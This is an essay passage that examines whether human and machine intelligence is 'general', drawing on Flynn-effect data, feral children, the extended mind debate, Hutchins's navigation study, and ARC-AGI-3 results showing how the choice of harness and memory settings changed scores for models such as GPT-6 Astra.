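| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a change in the law that kept pupils at school longer | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The last figure comes from children who were still at school, so some of that gain may fade. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found benefits that lasted into old age, and benefits in every broad kind of ability they looked at. This is good evidence that teaching improves performance on tests of thinking as well as tests of knowledge, but it is less clear that it improves anything general. In 2015, Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied about 1,000 Scots who had taken tests at ages 11 and 70. The results fitted best if schooling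 had raised particular skills rather than g.

Scores have also risen over time, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries. They found that scores rose by an average of 0.28 IQ points a year between 1909 and 2013, or 28 points over a century. Scores rose faster on tests of reasoning than on tests of acquired knowledge.

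Genes cannot explain such a fast change in scores. In Norway, where scores later fell, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that both the rise and the fall appeared between brothers in the same family, which points to changes in their surroundings. These could include better food and health as well as schooling, so learning may not explain all of the gain.

Taken at face value, the gains imply that an average person from a century ago would score about 72 today, close to the usual cut-off of 70 for intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe that most of our great-grandparents were so limited. He thought people had become used to sorting things into abstract categories, which helps them score well on the tests. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the expected answer is that both are mammals.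 If Flynn was right, people learned from their culture a way of thinking that many tests require, and those who had not learned it were much more intelligent than their scores suggest.

### Children who grew up without society

Chollet's more extreme example is feral children, who grow up in the wild. In the essay, he says they "become effectively animals" and can no longer learn human language or behaviour. This would be strong evidence if we could trust the reports.

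But we usually do not know what these children were like before, and some parents may have abandoned their child because of an existing disability. The children also went without food, safety and affection, so we cannot tell how much harm came from the lack of culture. Some stories are probably untrue, such as the story of Amala and Kamala, two Indian girls whom a missionary claimed to have found among wolves in 1920. The case of Genie, a Californian girl, is much better documented, but her father had kept her isolated and abused her until she was 13.

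An experiment in Romania is more informative. Charles Nelson and colleagues studied 136 young children in Bucharest orphanages and moved a randomly chosen half to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others and 109 for children who had always lived with their own families. The 8-point difference must come from the move. But foster parents gave the children affection and attention as well as language and teaching, so even this experiment does not isolate the effect of culture.

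Deaf children in Nicaragua show that people can sometimes create together what they would usually learn from earlier generations. When new schools brought these children together from the late 1970s, they had no common sign language, and their teachers did not teach them one. Once they had one another to communicate with, they developed their own, and younger children then made its grammar more complex.

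### Chollet's argument from externalised intelligence

Chollet combines these ideas into an argument about the limits of a single mind:

1. A person who grows up without culture develops hardly any human intelligence.
2. When someone solves a hard problem, earlier generations, other people, notation and computers do most of the work.
3. So human intelligence is mostly in our civilisation, not in our brains.
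4. Our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit what we can achieve.
5. So a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more.

Yudkowsky answers the first step with an example from vision. The visual cortex does not develop well without visual input, but nobody concludes that light contains the ability to see. Light was always present during evolution, so visual development could come to depend on it. Children also always had other people around them, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could develop alone. We therefore can't infer how much information other people supply from the fact that a child needs them.

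This is a good reply about things that all human societies share, such as having a language, but it doesn't apply to things that differ between societies. Evolution could not have prepared the brain specifically for algebra or a recipe for manioc, because our ancestors could not rely on encountering them. Most of that information does come from other people.

The second step is true of most modern science, though Chollet exaggerates when he suggests that a researcher's own thinking may matter little more than one transistor on a chip. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, points out that many physicists had more time, colleagues and books than Einstein did as a patent clerk, but he was the one who discovered special relativity. This shows that individual ability affects who makes a discovery, but not that the discovery would never have happened without that person. Newton and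 Leibniz developed calculus independently, which suggests that the mathematics of the time had made it possible for more than one person.

The third step assumes that we can divide intelligence into a part from the brain and a part from civilisation. But the two may multiply, like the width and length of a field. A field 2 metres wide and 50 metres long has an area of 100 square metres, and nobody can say how much of that area comes from the length. An extra metre of length would add 2 square metres, while an extra metre of width would add 50. If brains and culture combine in this way, a rich culture makes a better brain more useful, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

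*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems with the help of technology. In these terms, Chollet has good evidence that techne depends on civilisation, but that does not show that individual intelligence has stopped mattering.

For the fourth step, Chollet argues that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional power over their circumstances. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a very different brain could do. He adds that chimpanzees have surroundings too, yet humans are much smarter.

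Raising a chimpanzee in human surroundings does not remove the difference between it and a human child. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home, much like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Other chimpanzees have learned many more words in sign language, but none has come close to an ordinary child's command of language.

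So the brain clearly matters, but this is consistent with Henrich's and Tomasello's view that human brains are special largely in their ability to learn from others. We also can't infer from it how much a further improvement would add. The step from apes to humans may have been unusually important because it allowed culture to start accumulating, which can happen only once.

Yudkowsky also doubts that adding more people makes a group proportionally smarter. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against thousands of people who discussed their moves in a forum. In a similar example from Crivello, 1.2 million players jointly controlled a Pokémon game and took 394 hours to finish it, while one child needs about 25.

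These examples show that a crowd can be worse than one person at a task that one person can do. They don't show this for tasks that need many kinds of expertise, such as building a 747. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* seems right that people in societies and organisations are closer to general than individuals are, and that institutions have their own blind spots.

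### Learning Go without human games

People learn Go from stronger players and from records of old games, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could reinvent that knowledge alone and beat a professional. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake human reasoning and science in the same way.

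The result refutes the idea that a learner always needs a civilisation's knowledge to surpass it. But AlphaGo Zero still had to accumulate a great deal of experience, playing about 4.9 million games in those three days. Someone who played four games a day would need more than 3,300 years to play that many, which is longer than the written record of Go. Yudkowsky himself says civilisation taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", and the program did the same thing far faster and within a single system.

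Several features of Go made this possible. The rules are completely known, so a computer can simulate a game exactly and with little computation. Every game has a clear result, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength. Medicine has none of these advantages. Testing a drug may take years, the outcome may be unclear, and a perfect simulation of a patient would already have to contain much of the knowledge the learner was supposed to discover.

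Mathematics is much closer to Go, because a computer can check a formal proof. Even there, the rules do not specify which theorems are worth proving. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence about fields with fast and exact feedback, but not about how much of what people know could be learned in the same way.

### Large AI models as cultural technologies

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without records of human games, large language models are trained on human writing. In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents. They compared them with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model similarly reorganises what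 many people have written.

Gopnik has contrasted this with how children explore the world for themselves. In a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she described asking children, adults and language models whether they would use a ruler or a teapot to draw a circle without a compass. People associate rulers with drawing, but a teapot has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the models did so less often. Those models are now old, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as evidence about current systems.

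The comparison with printing explains how a model can contain so much knowledge about a world it has never explored. But something can be both a cultural technology and an intelligent agent. If Henrich and Tomasello are right, intelligent adults also owe most of their abilities to what other people worked out, so learning from culture can't disqualify a machine from being intelligent. Developers also train many models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned than to summarising text.

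Asking what a model adds separates the two views better. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* describes cumulative technology as depending on both faithful transmission and innovation. Printing transmits ideas but does not invent them. If a model repeatedly finds useful solutions that are not in its training data, and people or other models can build on them, then it contributes to both transmission and innovation, and the comparison with printing leaves out part of what it does.

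## Tools, notation and built surroundings as parts of thinking

People inherit paper, numerals, charts and roads from earlier generations. Someone who does well with these things may succeed partly because of them, which makes it hard to say how general that person's own intelligence is.

### The ant on the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon imagines an ant walking home across a beach. Its path looks irregular and complicated because the ant keeps turning to get around pebbles and small dunes. But the ant may be following a simple rule, such as heading for home and going round whatever is in the way. Most of the complexity in the path comes from the beach. Simon suggests that people are also quite simple, and that their behaviour looks complex largely because their surroundings are.

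An obvious objection is that a chess master and a beginner do very different things with the same board, so the difference can't come from the board. Simon answers by treating most of what people have stored in memory as part of the surroundings in which they think. The "person" is then only a small set of basic processes, and it is much less surprising that these processes turn out to be simple.

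People also differ from the ant in rearranging the beach, sometimes just to make their next decision easier.

### Turning pieces, plotting positions and matching quantities

In the video game Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall down the screen, and the player turns and slides each one to fit the pieces below. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported in 1994 that players turn pieces more often than they need to in order to place them. Turning a piece on the screen and looking at it is quicker than imagining the turn. A 90-degree turn on the screen takes about 0.1 seconds, plus about 0.2 seconds to choose the button, while imagining it takes about a second. Players also sometimes slide a piece to the wall and back before dropping it from a height, apparently to check that it is above the right column.

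Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, meaning physical actions that make thinking easier or more reliable. In 1996 they reported that as people got better at the game, they undid a larger share of their moves, which suggests the extra moves are not just clumsiness. But in 2011 Marc Destefano, John Lindstedt and Wayne Gray found that such moves become less common with expertise, possibly because very good players no longer need the help.

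Edwin Hutchins studied a larger system in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), which describes navigation on a US Navy ship. Near land, the crew worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and reported the compass bearing of each one. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a crew member called the plotter drew a line on the chart from each landmark along its bearing. The point where the lines crossed was the ship's position.

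The chart let the crew find their position by drawing lines instead of doing trigonometry. They had a similar shortcut for speed. A ship covers about 100 yards in three minutes for every knot of speed, so a ship whose position changes by 1,500 yards in three minutes is travelling at about 15 knots (more precisely, 14.8). Hutchins argues that such tools replace a hard task with one that people already do well, such as lining up a ruler, rather than making anyone's mind stronger.

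Words can also work as tools. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) tested the Pirahã, a people in the Brazilian Amazon whose language has no words for exact numbers, not even for one. Participants saw a row of spools of thread and had to put out the same number of balloons. They were almost always right when they could place the balloons next to the spools. When the researchers hid the spools before participants responded, or asked for a row at right angles to the original, participants gave only roughly the right number, with larger errors for larger numbers.

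Frank and colleagues concluded that people can understand exact equality without number words, but need the words to keep track of an exact quantity over time or from place to place. In 2012 some of the same researchers had English speakers do similar tasks while repeating speech aloud, and these speakers also relied on estimates. Number words therefore seem to help while people are using them, rather than permanently changing how the mind handles quantities. The claim that exact matching needs no words is less certain, because Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported in 2012 that Pirahã speakers in another village made mistakes even with the spools in front of them.

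People who have learned number words can count silently without using any object. A chart does a similar job but remains outside the head. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference in location matters.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some external objects can be parts of a person's mind, not only aids to it. This claim is called the extended mind thesis.

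Clark and Chalmers begin with three people playing Tetris. One imagines a piece turning, another presses a button to turn it, and the third has a brain implant that turns an image of the piece as fast as the computer does. Most people would say that the player with the implant is thinking. But the button does the same job as the implant, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat it differently. They state this as the parity principle: when something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the thinking.

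They then apply the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the museum too. The argument is as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to use.
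2. The notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga.
3. By the parity principle, it doesn't matter that the notebook is outside his head.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and the notebook is part of his mind.

Clark and Chalmers argue that explaining Otto's trip by saying he believed only that the address was in his notebook adds an unnecessary step. We don't explain Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then checked it.

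The thesis counts a book as part of its owner's mind only under certain conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted each piece of information at some point in the past, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. An encyclopedia that someone rarely opens would fail at least the first condition.

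### A cause of thinking or a part of it

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can cause thinking without being part of it. They give the example of a thermostat in which a metal strip bends as the room gets warmer. The bending affects the room by switching the heating on or off, but it takes place only in the strip. In the same way, they argue, Otto's notebook may affect his thinking, and be affected by it, while all the thinking takes place in his brain.

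This objection would refute someone who argued from the causal link alone. Clark replied that the argument rests on the job the notebook does, and that the close link matters only because the notebook could not do that job without it. He added that the notebook's inability to think on its own is no objection, since no single neuron thinks either.

Adams and Aizawa therefore need some other reason to exclude the notebook. They suggest that the marks in it mean something only because people agree on what they mean, while thoughts have meaning of their own. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, similarly holds that a tool has only the intelligence it gets from the person who designed or uses it. But some thoughts also depend on agreed meanings. Someone who solves a logic puzzle by imagining overlapping circles is clearly thinking, even though the circles stand for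 groups of things only by convention.

Robert Rupert proposed in 2004 that thinking instead takes place in the brain but relies heavily on outside objects, so it is embedded in its surroundings without extending into them. This explains Otto's trip equally well and doesn't require us to change our idea of where minds are. Rupert also points out that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves than if they only read it, but a notebook entry is equally legible either way. Psychologists who put human memory and notebooks in one category would find few laws that cover both.

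Clark can answer that this sets the standard for memory too high. If a Martian stored its memories as perfect pictures, its memory wouldn't show the same effects as ours, but we would still say that it remembered things. Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that this answer counts too much as part of the mind. A Martian could also be born with a library in its head, including books it had never looked at. If we would call those contents part of its mind, then by the parity principle an unread book in Otto's house is part of Otto's mind.

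The main difficulty for the extended mind thesis is that any standard for memory loose enough to include the notebook also includes things that almost nobody would accept as memory. Rupert's view seems safer, but the dispute doesn't affect what Otto can do. Both sides agree that he can find the museum with the notebook but not without it. The same is true of Turing's clerk and the paper. When we make a claim about generality, we need to say whether it covers the person alone or the person with the tool.

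### Success in places built for people

Bruiger writes that every species is by definition smart enough for its current niche, and that humans keep extending theirs through technology. A critic of human generality could use this as follows:

1. People do most tasks in places, with tools and in forms that other people have adapted to human abilities.
2. Adapting a task in this way makes it easier for people than it would otherwise be.
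3. So people's success at these tasks overstates how general they are.

The first two steps are true. Stairs suit human legs, signs use letters large enough for people to read, and spreadsheets arrange figures so people can find the ones they need. Even the unfamiliar kitchen in Wozniak's coffee test was designed by people for people.

People also choose which tasks to keep. Suppose a village wants to do ten things and can do four of them. It redesigns three others until people can manage them and gives up on the last three. Its success rate has risen from 40% to 100%, although nobody's brain has changed. Similarly, employers rarely advertise a job that nobody can do, so a list of occupations is already skewed towards tasks that suit human abilities.

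One could reply that remaking surroundings is itself a general ability. Beavers remake rivers only by building dams, whereas people have remade their surroundings for farming, surgery, sailing and accountancy. People have also found ways to bring problems within reach of their senses. Most bat calls are too high for them to hear, for example, so they have built detectors that lower the pitch. Bruiger adds that the human world changes faster and faster, and that adapting to it requires more general intelligence, so built surroundings add some demands as well as removing others.

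The difficulty with this reply is that most people inherit what they use through cumulative culture and have redesigned very little of it. The ability to remake surroundings could therefore belong to societies over many generations, while each person mainly has the ability to use the results.

An experiment could partly separate these explanations. Researchers would choose a problem that nobody has yet adapted to people and divide participants into three groups. One group would get tools that other people had designed for the problem, one would get raw materials and plenty of time, and one would have to start at once with nothing. Suppose the group with finished tools solved 90% of cases and the group with nothing solved 20%. If the group with raw materials solved 80%, most of the success would come from the participants' own ability to remake their surroundings. If it solved only 25%, most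 would come from the tools' designers.

A single problem would not be enough, because a beaver would also do well if the problem were damming a stream. The researchers would need many unrelated problems, including some remote from human senses. They would also need to compare individuals with groups, and short periods with long ones. The existing evidence covers only small parts of this, such as the people who did well at making stone flakes from raw materials without a teacher, and the starving explorers who did badly at Cooper Creek.

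Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a human success. Biologists tried for about fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and in 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold could do so accurately for most single proteins. A defender of human generality can say that people again built a tool that brought a problem within reach, while a critic can say that people never learned to do the task and a machine does it for them. If every machine people build counts as part of human ability, no machine could ever show a limit to that ability.

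### Who does the multiplication?

The same question comes up with a simple multiplication such as 4,738 × 6,295. A person working in her head can multiply 4,738 by 5, 90, 200 and 6,000, which gives 23,690, 426,420, 947,600 and 28,428,000. She has to remember each result while working out the next, then add all four to get 29,825,710. A few people can do this after a lot of training, but most would forget a digit.

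Almost anyone who learned long multiplication at school can multiply two four-digit numbers with pencil and paper. This takes the same sixteen single-digit multiplications as doing it mentally, but the person needs to keep in mind only one of them at a time, the digit to carry, and where to write the result. The columns show which digits are tens, hundreds and thousands.

With a table of logarithms, she doesn't have to multiply, because whoever calculated the table has already done most of the work. She looks up the logarithms of the two numbers, adds them (3.6756 + 3.7990 = 7.4746), and finds the number with that logarithm. The answer is about 29,830,000, correct to four figures.

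An institution could also serve as part of thinking. In the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of a huge set of logarithm tables for the French government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group of planners used them to lay out columns, and several dozen workers filled in the columns using only addition and subtraction. An office could divide up the long multiplication of 4,738 × 6,295 in the same way, with one clerk for each of the four rows and a fifth to add them. None of the clerks would need to know how to do the whole multiplication.

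The office can multiply four-digit numbers, but it would be misleading to say that any of these clerks can. Changing the task shows more about where the general ability lies. The same instructions still work for a different pair of four-digit numbers, but for a square root somebody has to work out new ones, and a clerk who only follows instructions can't help with that. The person on her own with paper might manage it if she understands why the method works.

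Sometimes no single person works out the new method. As Hutchins's ship was entering harbour, its main compass failed, and the crew had to calculate each bearing by adding several numbers, including corrections for errors in the magnetic compass. They shared the work in various ways over the next few dozen bearings before settling on an efficient arrangement that nobody had planned. It makes sense here to credit the whole crew with adapting, although each member solved a small part of the problem.

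### One model with two kinds of memory

AI researchers face the same choice about what to count. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of short computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Models play through a harness, the software that supplies their inputs, memory and tools during a test.

A model scores well on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark only if it finishes levels in few actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a level's score is the human number of actions divided by the model's, then squared, up to a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the human number for each game came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person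 would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48%.

OpenAI had looked into the harness because its model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

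According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that a harness must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge about its format. He accepted general settings available to all of a developer's customers, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction. These are the scores on a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish, as given in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

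| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large in every row. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

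ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things and reports their results separately. The Standard harness shows how models from different developers compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. A week later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cited both scores and added that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

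Astra is in a similar position to Otto with the Standard harness, and is more like Inga with the adapter. With the Standard harness, it can rely on its notes but can't remember the thinking that led to them. It coped partly by inventing a compact shorthand, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" specified how to change two coloured mechanisms and in what order.

The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people in this respect, because the human testers had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The Standard result is still informative because it also tests whether a model can decide what to write down, and Astra evidently leaves out a lot that it needs.

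Letting a model keep its own reasoning is very different from giving it someone else's. In a test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-written harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who wrote the harness supplied most of the intelligence in the first result, much as the mathematicians and planners did for de Prony's tables.

Notes from another model can have a similar effect. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33% by itself and 96.42% with notes from GPT-5.6. Agno, which sells software for building AI agents, cautions that it used only the public demonstration games, which are easier than the private ones. After Astra's release, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official test. Such scores are self-reported.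 To tell how much of the improvement comes from the model, we would need to test the same harness, unchanged and without notes from earlier attempts, on games new to both its developers and the model.

In another experiment, ARC Prize used the PRO-LONG harness, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle fights and predict the guards' patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the human testers had nothing comparable, which is the right way to compare Astra with those testers. But Astra made these tools itself during the game, so its success with them is better evidence of generality than success with a harness that already contains a strategy.

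## Is the human range the right yardstick?

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes with the number human testers take, and most definitions of AGI also use people as the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues call this standard misguided. They think people see only the problems they can conceive and mistake that range for generality.

### A net with two-inch holes

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life with a net whose holes are two inches wide. After many catches, the man concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The charge of parochialism is that people make the same mistake about problems. Any survey limited to problems that human minds have solved will suggest that human minds can solve every problem.

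If researchers compile a list of tasks by asking people which ones matter, the list will favour tasks that people can do. But we can't tell from this bias alone how many tasks the list leaves out, and it might leave out very few.

People can also describe many problems they cannot solve. Anyone can ask a friend to repeat 1,000 digits after hearing them once, and biologists have found that bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that look plain to us. Stating a problem usually takes less ability than solving it, so people can discover some of their own limits. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people feel general because they "can't perceive" their blind spots, but their main examples, chess and echolocation, involve limits that people have noticed. Neither side has evidence about problems that nobody can conceive.

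### The dilemma

Goldfeder and colleagues go on to argue that no definition of general intelligence can work:

1. A definition covers either every computable task or only some tasks.
2. If it covers every task, no finite system can be strong at all of them, so nothing can meet the definition.
3. If it covers only some tasks, such as those humans can do, then whatever meets it is not really general.
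4. So every definition is either unachievable or inconsistent.

This would rule out the measures of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet, as well as the definition in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which is based on the abilities of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that nobody could assess OpenAI's economic definition, because the list of tasks to test would keep growing.

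The third step works only if "general" means "without any limit". If generality comes in degrees, the dilemma refutes claims to unlimited generality but not comparisons between people, octopuses and machines.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) reaches the related but more careful conclusion that claims about AGI are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, their weights, the standard of success and the resources allowed. He also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can make a system lose the label "AGI". Suppose the label requires an average success rate of 90% and a system scores exactly that. Moving any weight from tasks it handles to tasks it fails will put it below 90%. But moving 1% of the weight changes the average by at most one percentage point, so the system's measured ability is almost the same. This is a good reason to report a score instead of a yes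 or no.

### What "utility" brings back

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

One advantage of the proposal is that it includes useful problems that people are bad at, such as predicting protein shapes. Another is that an SAI does not need to be good at everything at once, because it can learn tasks as they come up. But the same is true of a general learner, so Goldfeder and colleagues cannot consistently accept this defence for SAI and reject general intelligence merely because energy is finite.

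Measuring speed of learning also requires a set of tasks and a weight for each. Suppose one system learns protein folding in one day and plumbing in 100 days, while another takes 100 days for protein folding and one day for plumbing. With equal weights, both average 50.5 days. If protein folding has a weight of 0.9 and plumbing 0.1, the first system averages 10.9 days and the second 90.1. The weights have to come from utility, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possibilities and call the choice largely separate from their argument.

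Both possibilities depend on what people want, so SAI still has a human yardstick, based on human interests as well as human abilities. That is an improvement if we want machines to do useful things that people cannot do. But someone still has to measure how well humans perform to show that machines "exceed humans".

### Echoes and numerals

Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as a task that some animals do well and people cannot do at a high level. Bats catch insects in the dark by listening to the echoes of their own calls. No person can do that, but people can learn a simpler form. In 2021 Liam Norman and colleagues reported on 26 blind and sighted people who spent ten weeks learning to echolocate by clicking their tongues. All of them improved, and a few did about as well as expert human echolocators on some tests.

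Echolocation shows a low limit on what people can do with human ears and mouths. It is weaker evidence that people cannot learn skills evolution did not prepare them for, since even adults with normal sight made progress in ten weeks.

A chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to beat people at something much closer to pure thinking. In an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published in 2007, five numerals appeared on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares. Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for only 0.21 seconds, he got about 80% of trials right, while university students got about 40% right.

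But Ayumu had practised far more than the students, so the original comparison could not show whether the difference came from species or experience. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and they matched his accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result with two more people in 2010. These samples are tiny, but two people are enough to show that the human brain can do the task.

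### No ladder of minds

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds cannot be ranked and "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He says that every living species is equally evolved, and that nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus in order of intelligence. Squirrels, for example, can by his account remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years.

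The claim about squirrels goes well beyond the best-known experiment. In 1991 Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman showed that grey squirrels could find nuts they had buried up to 12 days earlier, but each squirrel had buried only ten. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, would be a better example. It hides tens of thousands of seeds in autumn and can find many of them months later. Kelly is right that some animals have remarkable abilities without human-like abilities in other areas.

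His conclusion doesn't follow, however. All living species have equally long evolutionary histories, but a whale is still larger than a mouse. We can also compare some minds even if intelligence has many dimensions. If one mind does at least as well as another on every dimension and better on some, we can rank it higher without combining the dimensions into one number. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar standard for superintelligence, which requires an AI to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. This doesn't show that anyone can build such a system.

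Kelly thinks nobody can build a mind that excels at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. He compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things, but none very well. He also points out that no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does physically. These are reasons to doubt that one system will be the best possible at everything, but not that it could beat people at everything, because people are not the best possible at each task either. In the same way, a new Swiss Army knife could cut better than an old knife made only for cutting.

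Kelly also argues that human minds cannot be general because they sit in a corner of the space of possible minds. But a mind's generality depends on the range of problems it can handle, which its position in that space does not determine. Similarly, a traveller from a remote village may visit more countries than one from the capital.

### Human-centred bias

Researchers may also judge other minds unfairly on human tasks. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the double mistake of treating human performance as the standard for an ability and imagining that performance to be better than it is.

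Most people get the four-card puzzle wrong, often by turning over A and 2. Yet if a language model chose the same cards, a critic might conclude that it could not reason. Buckner has also questioned the common complaint that image classifiers need millions of examples while children need only a few. A child who turns a toy over for a minute gets a great many views of it, and counting these as one example understates how much the child has seen.

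The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two further biases in tests of language models. One is to overlook a side condition that prevents a system from showing an ability it has. In 2023, for example, Andrew Lampinen re-examined an experiment in which people had handled sentences nested inside other sentences better than models. Only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less content than the human training, they consistently did better than the people had. The settings that discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves are a more recent case.

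The other bias is to deny that a system has an ability because it uses a method that people do not. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small neural network had learned to add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, using sines and cosines. People don't add hours that way, but the method also worked on pairs of numbers the network had not seen in training.

An unfamiliar method may still fail where a human method would succeed, so researchers need to test it on varied problems. They can correct these biases and still use human tasks, as long as they give each test-taker a fair chance to show what it can do and judge each method by how well it works on other problems.

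### Why keep a human benchmark?

Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because they consider them "the only existing example of general intelligence". Even if that description is too generous, people learn a wider range of tasks than any other known animal, which shows that a physical system can have this breadth.

One example cannot show which of its features are necessary, though. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but engineers built the first aeroplanes with fixed wings and propellers. Likewise, human memory and attention might be only one way to achieve breadth of ability.

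A human benchmark is also practical. Designers can give the test to people, and if people succeed, the designers know that it is possible and that they didn't forget to provide necessary information. Human results also let them compare how efficiently people and AI systems solve a game, which a count of solved games doesn't measure. ARC Prize found that once leading models seem to understand how a game works, they generally act about as efficiently as people. It had expected that an AI system might need far more actions than a person even when it could solve a game.

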